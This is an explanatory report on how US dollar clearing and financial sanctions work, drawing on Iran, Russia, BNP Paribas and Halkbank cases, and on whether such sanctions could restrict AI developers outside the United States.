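# Dollar payments and sanctions as a means of restraining AI developers outside the United States

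## How does the United States gain power over payments between foreigners?

A government imposes financial sanctions by freezing the money of a person, company or state, or by forbidding its own citizens and banks to deal with them. Any government can give such orders to banks on its own soil. American sanctions reach much further because companies all over the world pay one another in dollars, and most of those dollars move between accounts at banks in the United States, even when neither buyer nor seller is American. Since the attacks of September 2001, the United States has used this power against terrorist networks, drug traffickers, and the governments and banks of countries such as Iran and Russia.

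AI developers outside the United States are a newer possible target of dollar sanctions. The US government already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese developer can rent computing in a third country and pays for it through the banking system. Whether the US government could also restrain developers through their payments depends first on how dollars move from one foreigner to another.

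The dollar's share of world payments depends on what is counted. On SWIFT, the Belgium-based network that carries payment messages between banks, dollars made up 51.3% of payments by value in October 2026, against 20.82% for the euro and 2.95% for the yuan, according to RIA Novosti's *Доля евро в расчетах через SWIFT достигла исторического минимума* (2026). The euro figure includes many payments that never leave the eurozone. Swift's *Global Currency Tracker* (2026) puts the dollar's share in May at 50.73% of all payments, and 59.10% excluding those inside the eurozone. The dollar also had 82.50% of trade finance, meaning the letters of credit and collections through which banks handle payment for goods. Renting computers is a service and rarely involves a letter of credit, so 59% is probably the better benchmark for an AI lab.

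Swift warns that its tracker does not cover the whole market, since banks have other ways of telling each other to pay. The gap matters most for China. Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, puts the yuan's share at 6% to 7% after adding transfers inside banks and payments over CIPS, China's system for clearing yuan (Ding, 2026, *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says*).

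### One payment, step by step

Suppose a Chinese AI lab owes a data-centre operator in Malaysia $10 million for rented computing. The lab uses a bank in Shanghai, and the operator uses one in Kuala Lumpur. Each bank keeps its dollars in a correspondent account, which is an account that one bank holds at another so that it can make payments in a foreign currency or in a country where it has no branch. The Shanghai bank has its account at Bank A and the Kuala Lumpur bank has its account at Bank B, both in New York.

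1. The lab tells its bank to pay, and the bank deducts $10 million from the lab's dollar balance. That balance is only a claim on the Shanghai bank. Everything so far has happened in China, under Chinese law.
2. The Shanghai bank sends Bank A a message over SWIFT with the names of the payer, the payee and the payee's bank. No money travels with the message. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative, and US law has no direct hold on it comparable to its hold on a New York bank.
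3. Bank A compares the names with the US sanctions lists and debits the Shanghai bank's correspondent account. This is where US law first attaches: an American bank is handling property in the United States.
4. Bank A pays Bank B over Fedwire or CHIPS, the two American systems for large payments. US law governs both systems and both banks.
5. Bank B runs its own check and credits the Kuala Lumpur bank's correspondent account. US law applies here too.
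6. The Kuala Lumpur bank credits the data-centre operator. Malaysian law governs this step, and Washington can influence it only by threatening the account in New York.

This transfer of dollars between banks on the books of US institutions is called dollar clearing. The payment consists only of changes to about six ledgers, and the ones that make it possible are in New York. If the two foreign banks use the same New York bank, step 4 is unnecessary because that bank moves the sum from one account to the other, but an American bank still handles the payment.

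Fedwire belongs to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and moves each payment individually and immediately from one bank's account at the Fed to another's. CHIPS belongs to The Clearing House, a company that large banks own. CHIPS members start the day with money on deposit at the New York Fed, and CHIPS then matches and offsets their payments. If Bank A owes Bank B $10 million and Bank B owes Bank A $9 million, only $1 million has to move. Payments Industry Intelligence's *CHIPS growth underlines enduring importance of high-value dollar payments infrastructure* explains that this lets members reuse cash sooner and tie up less of it.

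CHIPS had 42 participants in 2025 and carried an average of $2.01 trillion a day, according to The Clearing House's *CHIPS® Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026). The average rose to $2.21 trillion in the first four months of 2026. The Clearing House (2025) announced that the busiest day on record was 28 November 2025, with 1.21 million payments worth $2.97 trillion. The lab's rent would be about one part in 220,000 of an ordinary day's traffic. Software at a few dozen banks checks such a payment as it passes, without any official looking at it, and can detect only what the payment message contains.

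The names in the message therefore matter. The Shanghai bank could also have sent the payment details straight to Kuala Lumpur and a separate order, the "cover", through New York. For years a cover order did not have to name the customers, so the New York bank could see only that one foreign bank was paying another. SWIFT fixed this in November 2009 by introducing a message format that carries both customers' names.

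### Where US law takes hold

Most US sanctions are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It allows the president, after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, to freeze foreigners' property and forbid dealings with them. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers the sanctions programmes.

Most of the prohibitions bind "US persons". The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States, including the New York branch of a Chinese bank. If the lab in the example were under blocking sanctions, Bank A would have to put the $10 million in a frozen account instead of returning it, and report it to OFAC within ten business days. The lab would lose access to the money, and the operator would not receive the rent.

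A foreigner can also break US law without entering the country. IEEPA's penalties section (U.S. Code, *Penalties*, 2023) makes it unlawful to violate a sanction, to attempt or conspire to do so, or to "cause a violation". Congress added the wording on causing a violation in 2007, and it covers a foreign company that gets an unwitting New York bank to process a payment the bank should have stopped. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000 (a figure that rises with inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, which would be $20 million for the lab's rent. OFAC can impose a civil penalty without proving intent. Wilful violations carry fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison, and the authorities have ten years to bring a case, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the current text.

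Between April 2017 and November 2018, SCG Plastics, a trading company in Thailand, sold plastic resin from a joint venture in Iran. OFAC determined that it had "caused" US correspondent banks to process 467 dollar transfers worth about $291 million. The shipping papers obscured the resin's Iranian origin, and OFAC said this was why the banks let the money through. SCG Plastics settled for $20 million in April 2024. *$20 million penalty for sanctions evasion*, by the trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes OFAC's lesson for other foreign companies: using US banks carries this risk even where the trade itself might not otherwise violate OFAC's rules. OFAC would have had no such case if SCG Plastics had taken payment in Thai baht. Because the case was settled, no court tested OFAC's reading of the law.

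BNP Paribas, a Paris-based bank, pleaded guilty in Manhattan in July 2014 to conspiring to violate IEEPA and the Trading with the Enemy Act, and agreed to penalties of $8.9736 billion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*, the bank admitted moving more than $8.8 billion through the US financial system from 2004 to 2012 for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients under sanctions. Sudan accounted for most of it, about $6.4 billion in the year to June 2007.

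BNP Paribas tried to hide information that it thought would be visible in New York. It told other banks not to mention sanctioned clients in payments bound for the United States, and it deleted the clients' names from messages. In 2006, after some Cuban payments were held up in the United States, it removed the references to Cuba and resent the money as a lump sum. It used intermediaries for Sudanese payments. In August 2005, a compliance officer warned colleagues that nine Arab banks held accounts at BNP Paribas only to clear dollars for Sudanese banks, and that this amounted to getting around the US embargo.

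None of the clients was American, but the business was a US crime because the dollars passed through US banks. BNP Paribas forfeited $8.8336 billion, almost exactly the amount it had moved through them, and paid a $140 million fine. New York State's banking regulator also suspended dollar clearing through the bank's New York branch for a year in the lines of business at fault.

Two features of the BNP Paribas case limit how far it applies to an AI lab's banks. BNP Paribas acted knowingly and hid what it was doing, against its own lawyers' advice. It also had a New York branch, which meant it had a licence to lose and staff whom prosecutors could question. A mid-sized bank in Kuala Lumpur may have no US licence or staff, but the US government has a different instrument for such banks.

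Everything described so far concerns primary sanctions, which require a link to the United States through an American party, American goods or a payment through an American bank. Secondary sanctions threaten foreigners with penalties for any dealings with a target, even those with no such link. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, point out that many of the Iran sanctions that President Trump restored in 2018 applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States.

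Suppose the lab pays its rent in yuan instead, so that no New York bank handles the payment. If a US sanctions programme provides for it, the Treasury can still tell the Kuala Lumpur bank to choose between the lab and its correspondent account at Bank B. The Treasury has no authority over a Malaysian bank, but it can order every American bank to close that bank's accounts. Step 5 would then be impossible for all of the bank's customers, including palm-oil exporters with no connection to the lab. A bank with a large dollar business will nearly always drop the lab. The threat matters much less to a bank that does no dollar business, and a government that wants to keep trading with a sanctions target can reserve such a bank for that trade.

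### What each list forbids

News reports tend to say that Washington has "blacklisted" a Chinese company without saying on which list. For payments the difference is large.

| Instrument | Agency | What it forbids | Effect on the lab's $10 million payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN (Specially Designated Nationals) list | OFAC | US persons may not deal with the target and must freeze its property | If the lab is on the list, Bank A freezes the money |
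| CAPTA list, for foreign banks | OFAC | US banks may not open or keep correspondent accounts for the listed bank, or may do so only on strict conditions | If the Shanghai bank is on the list, it may have no New York account to pay from, and the lab must find another bank |
| NS-CMIC list, for Chinese companies with ties to the military or to surveillance | OFAC | US persons may not buy or sell the company's publicly traded securities | The payment goes through |
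| Entity List | Commerce Department | Nobody may supply the company with US-controlled goods or technology without a licence | The payment goes through, though a bank that knowingly finances an illegal shipment breaks export law |

A lab on the Entity List may be unable to buy American chips but still be free to pay its rent in dollars. Of the four, only the SDN list directly cuts a company off from dollar payments.

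Blocking also applies to companies that are not named on the list. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons together own half of it or more, directly or indirectly, so two blocked shareholders with 30% and 25% are enough. In a chain of companies, OFAC applies the 50% test at each link rather than multiplying the stakes. If a blocked lab owns 50% of a holding company that owns 50% of a data-centre business, the data-centre business is blocked, although the lab's arithmetical share is only 25%. Control without ownership does not trigger the rule. A company whose blocked founder has 49% of the shares and every vote on the board is technically free to trade, though OFAC advises caution. The rule does not extend to the ban on investing in companies on the NS-CMIC list.

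OFAC can also loosen a sanction by issuing licences. A general licence is a published permission that anyone who meets its terms may use without applying, whereas a specific licence goes to one applicant. The Treasury often issues a general licence on the day it lists a large company, to give customers and creditors time to wind up their dealings. General licences can also exempt part of a corporate group. General License 94, for example, authorised transactions with the former European arm of the Russian bank VTB and, under the same 50 percent test, with the companies that arm owned (Akin Gump, 2024). A sanction on an AI lab could come with similar exceptions, such as for foreign hospitals or firms that had built its models into their software.

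In practice, banks and other firms refuse a good deal of lawful business because they fear a sanctions penalty, which is known as overcompliance. Bank A might earn a few tens of dollars for moving the lab's $10 million. If the lab turns out to be half-owned by a blocked company, the maximum penalty is $20 million, and OFAC can still investigate ten years later. Turning away a legitimate Chinese start-up, by contrast, loses the bank almost nothing.

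Prosecutors have intended something like this effect. When the Manhattan district attorney, Cyrus Vance, announced the BNP Paribas plea, he counted seven such cases against large international banks since 2009, with forfeitures of about $12 billion, and credited them with "a fundamental change in the way all banks conduct their business". Vance was praising his own office's work, but the incentive he described is real. It makes sanctions deter more than they prohibit, but also makes them harder to aim, because the government can't control how broadly frightened banks will read a narrow prohibition. A lab might lose its bank because it is on the Entity List, even though the listing has no bearing on payments.

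### Dollars that clear outside the United States

Some dollar payments do avoid New York, at least when considered individually. Hong Kong has had its own system for clearing dollars since 2000, with HSBC as the settlement bank. If the Shanghai bank and the Kuala Lumpur bank both take part, directly or through another member, the lab's $10 million can move between them on HSBC's books in Hong Kong during Asian business hours. If the lab and the operator hold dollar accounts at the same Hong Kong bank, the payment is even simpler, because that bank can just change the two balances.

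In such cases, no US bank screens the payment or has the chance to freeze it, and the US government loses its clearest basis for charging someone with "causing" a violation. Hong Kong's government does not enforce US sanctions.

Settling dollar payments in Hong Kong only partly avoids US power, because a dollar balance there is a promise to pay dollars, and a bank that makes such promises needs actual dollars to back them. HSBC keeps those dollars in the United States. When more money flows out of the Hong Kong system than into it, the difference is settled in New York. OFAC has pursued a bank over this kind of indirect link. British Arab Commercial Bank, a London lender with no US offices, handled payments for Sudanese clients through an account outside the United States, but it funded that account with bulk dollar transfers through US banks. It settled with OFAC for $4 million in 2019.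 No court ruled on this case either, and a court might not accept that funding an account in bulk brings every later payment from it under US sanctions.

HSBC and the other big banks in Hong Kong are in any case unlikely to try clearing dollars offshore for a sanctioned company. They have large American businesses and New York correspondent accounts, and the United States could threaten them with secondary sanctions whatever route the payment took. HSBC already agreed in 2012 to pay about $1.9 billion over money-laundering and sanctions failures. Offshore clearing is therefore most useful to a client that banks are willing to serve but would rather not disclose in New York, and it does little for a company on the SDN list.

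### Weaponized interdependence

Scholars call this kind of power "weaponized interdependence", a term from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They argue that the networks beneath global markets tend to concentrate, contrary to an older view that markets spread power by making everyone depend on everyone else. A new bank joins the payment system that most other banks already use because the people it wants to pay are there, and each new member makes the system harder to leave. A rival has to offer something better and also persuade many users to move at about the same time. This leaves a few heavily connected hubs, mostly in the United States and its allies. Nobody built the hubs as weapons, but a state with legal authority over one can use it in two ways.

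Farrell and Newman call one of them the "panopticon effect", in which the state collects the information that passes through the hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a single guard could watch every inmate. In 1992 SWIFT refused a request for its records from the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering. After September 2001 the US Treasury served SWIFT with subpoenas, which it found hard to resist because it kept a duplicate of its records at a data centre in Virginia. For years the Treasury secretly searched those records for terrorist finance.

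The "chokepoint effect" is the power to shut others out of the hub or to punish them for using it. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. In 2018 SWIFT again removed key Iranian banks after American threats, although this time the EU opposed the move.

Washington may find monitoring AI developers' payments (the panopticon) as useful as blocking them (the chokepoint). An agreement with the EU limits the SWIFT programme to terrorism investigations, but US investigators can demand Bank A's own records, which show which lab paid which data centre, when, and how much. Officials could therefore learn a good deal about where a Chinese developer rents its computing without blocking any payments.

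Farrell and Newman argue that a state can exploit a hub on its territory only if it has the laws and agencies to do so. The EU had SWIFT's headquarters but nothing like OFAC, so it could act only when its members agreed. The US government has enormous influence over internet companies but has used it far more for surveillance than to cut others off, partly because it lacked the legal means to order exclusions. In dollar clearing, it has both the hub and the agency. However, Farrell and Newman's detailed evidence concerns SWIFT and the internet, and they present it as a first test of the idea. They mention dollar clearing only as another place where the same pattern seems to hold, though the BNP Paribas case fits it well.

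The main objection is that a government able to hurt a target may still fail to get what it wants. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, accepts that control of a hub makes sanctions easier to impose, since a government needs fewer allies and has less to fear from rivals who might help the target. He therefore expects governments to use sanctions more often, but he does not think targets become more likely to give in. That still depends on such things as clear demands and whether the two sides expect to be in conflict again later. A state that expects more conflicts will not concede, because each concession weakens it for the next one. Drezner gives the examples of Iran and Venezuela, which made no concessions under the first Trump administration's financial sanctions. European companies, whose governments are American allies, did comply.

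By that standard, a demand that China rein in its leading AI developers looks unpromising. But Drezner's objection applies to coercion, the attempt to change a government's mind. It does not rule out sanctions that work by taking something away. A lab that cannot pay for computing has less of it, whatever Beijing decides.

Drezner also warns that a government that overuses its hub may lose it. Farrell and Newman largely agree, and think the greater danger comes from European allies, who could build an alternative more credibly than Russia or China could. Naked Keynesianism (2026), an economics blog, agreed in June that sanctions both display and erode American power, but objected that this critique leaves out the military side.

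There is little sign so far of a move away from dollar payments. The number of payments CHIPS handled each day, which inflation does not raise, was 44% higher in early 2026 than in 2018. The dollar's share of payments on SWIFT rose by 1.67 percentage points in October 2026, while the yuan's fell. But a bank that moves its business off SWIFT also drops out of SWIFT's statistics, so they would be slow to reflect the kind of departure Farrell and Newman have in mind.

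## What did exclusion from dollar payments do to the banks of Iran and Russia?

Iran and Russia are the largest economies whose banks the United States has tried to shut out of dollar payments. The effort against Iran has gone on longer. Washington closed Iran's routes to the dollar one at a time over several years, which gives a rough idea of what each step achieved.

### Iran's banks lose the dollar

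President Clinton barred American banks from most dealings with Iran in 1995, but the rules allowed "U-turn" payments, in which dollars entered New York and left again. A New York bank could pass on dollars for an Iranian customer as long as the money came from one non-Iranian foreign bank and went to another. If a Japanese refinery bought Iranian crude, its bank in Tokyo could send dollars through New York to a bank in London where the seller had an account. The Treasury excluded one Iranian bank, Bank Saderat, from this exception in September 2006 and ended it for all Iranian banks in November 2008.

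The end of the U-turn had little effect on Iran's oil trade. Iran exported about 2.5 million barrels a day in both 2008 and 2011. Its customers switched to euros, yen and other currencies, and their banks handled these payments because Washington still had no good way to punish banks for payments that didn't pass through New York.

In July 2010 Congress passed the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act (CISADA). If a foreign bank knowingly did significant business, in any currency, with Iran's Revolutionary Guards or the Iranian banks on the US sanctions list, the Treasury could order American banks to close its correspondent accounts. Treasury officials then visited foreign banks to explain this risk, and most gave up their Iranian clients without the Treasury having to penalise anyone.

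Another law, in December 2011, extended the threat to banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, which collected much of the country's oil money. It exempted countries that kept cutting their purchases of Iranian oil. From February 2013, those countries also had to keep their payments in accounts at home, where Iran could spend the money only on local goods or humanitarian supplies. An Indian refinery, for example, could still buy Iranian crude, but Iran's earnings stayed in an Indian bank.

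The European Union tightened its own sanctions at the same time. It ordered SWIFT to disconnect about 30 Iranian banks, which SWIFT did on 17 March 2012, and it stopped buying Iranian oil that July.

| Year | Payment sanctions | Iran's oil exports (million barrels a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | U-turn payments end in November | about 2.5 |
| 2011 | CISADA threatens foreign banks | about 2.5 |
| 2013 | Threat covers the central bank; many banks off SWIFT; EU embargo | about 1.1 |
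| 2017 | Most secondary sanctions lifted | about 2.5 |
| 2020 | Secondary sanctions restored, with no exemptions for oil buyers | under 0.5 |
| 2024 | Same sanctions, with much looser compliance in China | about 1.5 |

These are rounded estimates from the US Energy Information Administration and firms that track tankers. The figures since 2018 are the least certain because Iran disguises many of its shipments.

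Iran's exports fell by more than half between 2011 and 2013, and its trade with the European Union fell from about €28 billion to about €6 billion. No one knows how much of this the banking measures caused, because the embargo alone removed some of Iran's best customers and a European ban on insuring tankers deterred others. But the timing suggests that losing dollar clearing mattered much less than the later threat to other countries' banks.

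Iran also lost the use of money it had already earned. By 2015 it had more than $100 billion in foreign assets that it could not freely spend. Jack Lew, then the US Treasury secretary, estimated that Iran could use only about half of this even after sanctions ended, because the rest was tied up in Chinese projects or in loans that borrowers were not repaying.

### Bank of Kunlun

On 31 July 2012 the Treasury used CISADA against foreign banks for the first time. The two targets were a small Iraqi bank and China's Bank of Kunlun. Kunlun had been a city lender in Karamay, an oil town in Xinjiang, until the state-owned China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC) took it over in 2009. According to the Treasury, Kunlun had served at least six blacklisted Iranian banks and moved hundreds of millions of dollars for them. American banks had to close any accounts they kept for Kunlun.

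Kunlun had hardly any dollar business to lose. It continued to make and collect payments for Iran in euros and yuan and became the main bank for China's trade with the country. China imported about 440,000 barrels of Iranian oil a day in 2012 and about 550,000 in 2014. China's largest banks avoided business with Iran and kept their accounts in New York. Whether or not officials in Beijing planned it, China lost one minor bank's access to dollars but protected both its trade with Iran and its major banks.

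This was an easy test, though, because China had an exemption under the 2011 law and Washington was already tolerating the oil purchases. The Treasury also did not sanction CNPC, although its projects and bonds abroad made it far more vulnerable than its bank.

In October 2018, with a new round of sanctions weeks away, Kunlun told its customers that it would stop handling Iranian payments. It resumed in December, but only for goods that the US sanctions did not cover. Kunlun had already lost its US accounts, so it had little reason to do this for its own sake. Most likely, its owner, CNPC, feared that the United States would act against it too. A bank already cut off from the US financial system can probably keep a trade going only while the United States is unwilling to act against the bank's owner.

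### Relief in 2016 and the return of sanctions in 2018

Iran agreed in July 2015 to limit its nuclear programme, and in January 2016 the United States and the EU lifted most of the sanctions described above. SWIFT reconnected Iranian banks within weeks. Oil exports had returned to their old level by the end of the year.

The banks were much slower to return. American banks still could not handle Iranian payments, since the US government had not restored the U-turn exception, and several large European banks had recently paid heavy fines. In May 2016 John Kerry, the US secretary of state, met European bankers in London to assure them that lawful business with Iran was safe. HSBC's chief legal officer, Stuart Levey, who had run the Treasury's campaign against Iranian banks a few years earlier, replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that HSBC had no intention of doing any new business involving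 Iran.

Even a licence from OFAC was not always enough to get a dollar payment made. Iran had the equivalent of about $5.7 billion in Omani rials at Bank Muscat and wanted to convert it to euros, which required exchanging the rials for dollars first. A Senate subcommittee found in 2018 that OFAC had licensed the conversion and encouraged two American banks to carry it out, but both declined.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018 and had restored the secondary sanctions by November. This episode is a better test of American sanctions than 2012 because the EU stayed in the agreement and forbade European companies to comply with them. EU trade with Iran still fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019. According to the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE, 2025), European companies left because they could not risk losing access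 to the dollar and the US financial system.

France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX in January 2019 to settle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed its first transaction in March 2020, handled only a few more and wound down in 2023, according to *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The three governments couldn't make exporters with American customers use it.

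The International Monetary Fund estimated that the reserves Iran could access fell from $122.5 billion in 2018 to $4 billion in 2020. Most of the money it could no longer access still belonged to Iran, but was held in banks in countries such as South Korea and Iraq, which would not release it without American consent.

### Halkbank

Turkey paid for Iranian oil and gas through Halkbank, a state-owned Turkish lender, and US rules required the money to stay there. Prosecutors in Manhattan charged Halkbank in 2019 with helping Iran get it out. They accused the bank of secretly moving $20 billion, converting oil revenue into gold and cash, and inventing food shipments to justify transfers, according to *Judge to weigh US deal to end Halkbank prosecution* (Cohen, 2026). They alleged that about $1 billion of this passed through American banks. Halkbank pleaded not guilty and fought the case up to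 the Supreme Court, arguing that a US court could not try an arm of a foreign state.

The Justice Department settled with Halkbank in March 2026. The bank agreed to stay out of transactions that benefit Iran and to accept an outside monitor for 90 days. It paid nothing and admitted no crime. On 17 June a New York court approved the dismissal of the case, according to a bank announcement reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *US court dismisses case against Türkiye's Halkbank*.

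BNP Paribas had paid almost $9 billion over a smaller sum than the one in the Halkbank case. The two cases differ legally, since BNP Paribas pleaded guilty and far more of its money went through New York, but diplomacy was probably the decisive reason for the different outcomes. Turkey is a NATO ally, and its president, Erdoğan, had raised the prosecution with Trump in person. Cohen reports that, according to Erdoğan, Trump told him "the Halkbank problem is finished for us."

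The United States also never closed Halkbank's correspondent accounts during the six and a half years of the case, although it had the legal power to do so. Cutting off a large state bank would have hurt millions of depositors and the Turkish economy. That concern would be much greater with a bank such as Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest by assets, so if an AI lab banked there, the United States would find it easier to threaten the bank than to punish it.

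### Russia's banks in 2022

Several Russian banks, including the two largest, lost access to dollar payments within weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, the United States announced blocking sanctions on VTB, Russia's second-largest bank, and several others. It ordered American banks to close the accounts of Sberbank, which is Russia's largest bank and an AI developer, and imposed blocking sanctions on Sberbank in April. The EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks in March and three more, including Sberbank, in June. It left Gazprombank connected because European companies needed to pay for Russian gas.

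The effect on the banks themselves is best documented for payments in euros. Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch (2024), in *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data*, used confidential records from TARGET2, the European counterpart of Fedwire, which eurozone banks then used to settle payments with one another. They compared the accounts of sanctioned Russian banks with those of other Russian banks, day by day, before and after each measure. Their 2022 sample has more than 500 accounts over 570 business days.

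The EU's sanctions of 2014 only stopped certain Russian banks from raising money on European capital markets. Drott and his co-authors estimate that payments into those banks' accounts still fell by 59% and payments out by 50%. After the 2022 sanctions, both fell by about 92%. For banks that SWIFT disconnected, the fall was 99.9%, almost all of it in the few days between the EU's announcement of the ban and the date it took effect.

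The SWIFT result is solid. When Drott and colleagues looked at pairs of accounts instead of single ones, which controls for who was paying whom, the fall was still over 99%. The 92% figure is weaker, because the average effect of the 2022 sanctions is close to zero when accounts are paired. Asset freezes still show a very large effect in the paired comparison, but the restrictions on raising capital show none.

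Drott and his co-authors also found little sign that fear of sanctions reduced payments involving the Russian banks that the EU had spared. These banks' euro payments held up about as well as those of banks in Armenia or Kazakhstan, though not as well as those of Chinese banks. This is evidence against the strongest claims about overcompliance, at least for euro payments. Dollar payments might differ, since American penalties are much heavier. The records also exclude payments that moved to other systems, such as CIPS.

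### Whether the banks' customers stopped trading

A bank can lose almost all of its foreign payments while its customers continue making theirs through another bank. Jiao and Wei, in *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, used Russian customs records from January 2020 to December 2023 to measure how often this happened. In 2016, the ten disconnected banks had handled about a third of Russia's exports by value and about a quarter of its imports.

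Jiao and Wei assigned each Russian firm to the bank it had mainly used in 2017. They then compared firms with different banks on their imports of the same product from the same country in the same month. The table gives the estimated change for customers of the affected banks.

| What happened to the firm's bank | Imports from all countries | From Western countries | From China |
|---|---|---|---|
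| SWIFT disconnected it in March 2022 | −16% | −24% | −5% |
| SWIFT disconnected it in June 2022 | −17% | −37% | +9% |
| It was a Western bank, and most of these were leaving Russia | −41% | −49% | −35% |

Disconnection from SWIFT did significant harm to trade with the West but almost no harm to trade with China. Jiao and Wei attribute part of the difference to payment in yuan, which weakened the sanctions' effect wherever firms adopted it.

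The largest losses came after banks such as Citi and Deutsche Bank announced that they were leaving Russia, which Western governments had generally not required. The banks made this decision because of public pressure and their own view of the risks. Even from China, their customers' imports fell by about a third. Nearly nine out of ten firms used only one bank for their trade with a given country, so those that lost it had to start again with a bank they had no relationship with.

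These estimates measure losses relative to competitors. If a customer of VTB lost an order and a customer of another bank picked it up, the estimates count a loss even though Russia still received the goods. Russia as a whole earned a record trade surplus in 2022, mostly because energy prices were high. The study is better evidence of how cutting off a bank affects its client firms than of how it affects a country, and an AI lab is more comparable to a firm.

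### Banks that obey at home and expand abroad

Sanctions on a country also change how international banks behave, but not in the same way everywhere. *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2018) studies the loans and other assets that German banks held in sanctioned countries, using the monthly reports the banks must file with Germany's central bank. It covers eleven rounds of EU financial sanctions between 2002 and 2015, with about 2.4 million observations, and compares sanctioned with unsanctioned countries before and after each round.

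Banks located in Germany cut their holdings by 38%. Their foreign branches and subsidiaries made no cut on average, and those in countries outside the Financial Action Task Force, an anti-money-laundering body, increased their holdings by 66%. The increase may have been legal, because the data do not separate blacklisted customers from others in the same country. Efing and colleagues suggest that the banks may have moved lawful business to places with less paperwork.

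Efing, Goldbach and colleagues (2023) add in the journal version that even affiliates in countries that had enacted the same sanctions lent more if local institutions were weak. They put the domestic cut at about 37% in that version.

The leak was small overall, since affiliates outside the task force held only 2.6% of what all foreign affiliates held in sanctioned countries at the end of 2015. A leak of that size hardly matters in a campaign against a national economy, but it might be enough for a sanctioned AI lab, because a single company needs only one bank willing to serve it.

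An earlier study by Besedes, Goldbach and Nitsch, *You're Banned! The Effect of Sanctions on German Cross-Border Financial Flows*, found a similar pattern. Between 2005 and 2014, money flowing between Germany and 20 countries fell immediately and substantially when sanctions were imposed. But when the EU acted without the United Nations, flows to the targets' main trading partners rose, which the economists interpret as evasion.

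Advance notice weakens sanctions. *"Crime and Punishment"?* (Mamonov, Pestova and Ongena, 2023) studies Russian banks between 2014 and 2019, when the West imposed sanctions in stages. After the first announcement, banks that expected to be next moved assets out of foreign countries and borrowed more abroad while they still could. An AI lab that saw sanctions coming could similarly pay for a year of computing in advance.

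### The threat to banks in third countries

The 2022 measures applied mainly to Russian banks. A Chinese or Turkish bank that took yuan or lira from a Russian importer ran some risk of being sanctioned itself for helping a sanctioned company, but the United States had not specifically threatened its correspondent accounts.

Executive Order 14114, which President Biden signed on 22 December 2023, let OFAC penalise a foreign bank for a significant transaction connected with Russia's military industry. OFAC could close the bank's US accounts or block it altogether. CISADA had applied only to banks that acted knowingly, but the new order covered banks that took part "knowingly or unknowingly", according to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024).

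At first the order covered about 1,200 blacklisted Russian people and companies. Koning (2024), a blogger on money and payments, pointed out that foreign banks could still serve other Russians, even those under ordinary US sanctions. In June 2024 the Treasury widened the order to everyone blocked under its main Russia programme, a list of more than 4,000 names that included VTB and Sberbank. Nearly any payment from a large Russian bank now carried a risk for foreign banks.

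Banks reacted long before OFAC penalised any of them. At least eight Chinese banks, including Ping An Bank and Dongguan Rural Commercial Bank, stopped taking Russian payments entirely, according to IntelliNews' *Russia dumping the dollar for the yuan is an imperfect sanctions fix*. The payments moved to smaller banks without American ties, where each took 18 days on average.

Bank of China stopped handling payments with sanctioned Russian lenders in June 2024, according to The Moscow Times (*Bank of China Halts Payments With Sanctioned Russian Lenders*, 2024). Turkish banks also dropped Russian clients. Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński found in *Russia's weak spot* (2024), written for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, that banks in the United Arab Emirates began to refuse payments for Chinese electronics when the final customer was Russian.

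By mid-2024 Chinese banks were returning about 80% of Russian payments in yuan, according to Russian state-controlled media cited in The Kyiv Independent's *Chinese banks curb Russia transactions with eye on global financial markets*. If so, many of those payments must have gone through on a later attempt, because trade did not fall by nearly that much.

Chinese exports to Russia were 16% lower in March 2024 than a year earlier, and more than 10% lower in April. They then returned to the previous year's level, and in August they were 10% above it. Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński found that they hardly changed over the first eight months of 2024. Turkey's exports to Russia fell by about 20% in the first seven months, and Kazakhstan's and Armenia's fell by a similar amount.

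Governments could also protect the trade they cared about most. In August 2024, Russian oil and grain exporters were still receiving their money without trouble, according to banking sources cited by Reuters (reported in The Moscow Times, 2024). The companies that suffered were small and medium-sized importers of goods such as cars, clothes and electronics. Larger importers had the lawyers and accountants to find new payment routes.

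Some of those routes ran through small banks near the Russian border. Tom Keatinge, a financial crime specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, calls this a "burner bank strategy" in Radio Free Europe's *Russian And Chinese Banks Feel The Bite Of New U.S. Sanctions*. It resembles the earlier use of Bank of Kunlun, but on a larger scale. The border banks lacked the staff and systems to fully replace the big lenders, which is one reason payments became slow and expensive.

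Almost everything described above was a response only to the threat that OFAC would use its new power. It first used that power on a bank in January 2025, against Keremet Bank, a minor lender in Kyrgyzstan.

### How much of the fall lasted

China's exports to Russia in the first ten months of 2026 were $109.26 billion, 33% more than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs figures in Sputnik's *中国海关总署：前10个月中俄贸易额逾2400亿美元，超去年全年总额* (2026). That is nearly as much as in the whole of 2023, before the executive order. Total trade between the two countries fell in 2025, from about $245 billion to $227.9 billion, but weak Russian demand for Chinese cars was probably a bigger cause than the banks. The clearest effect of the order in the aggregate figures lasted about two months.

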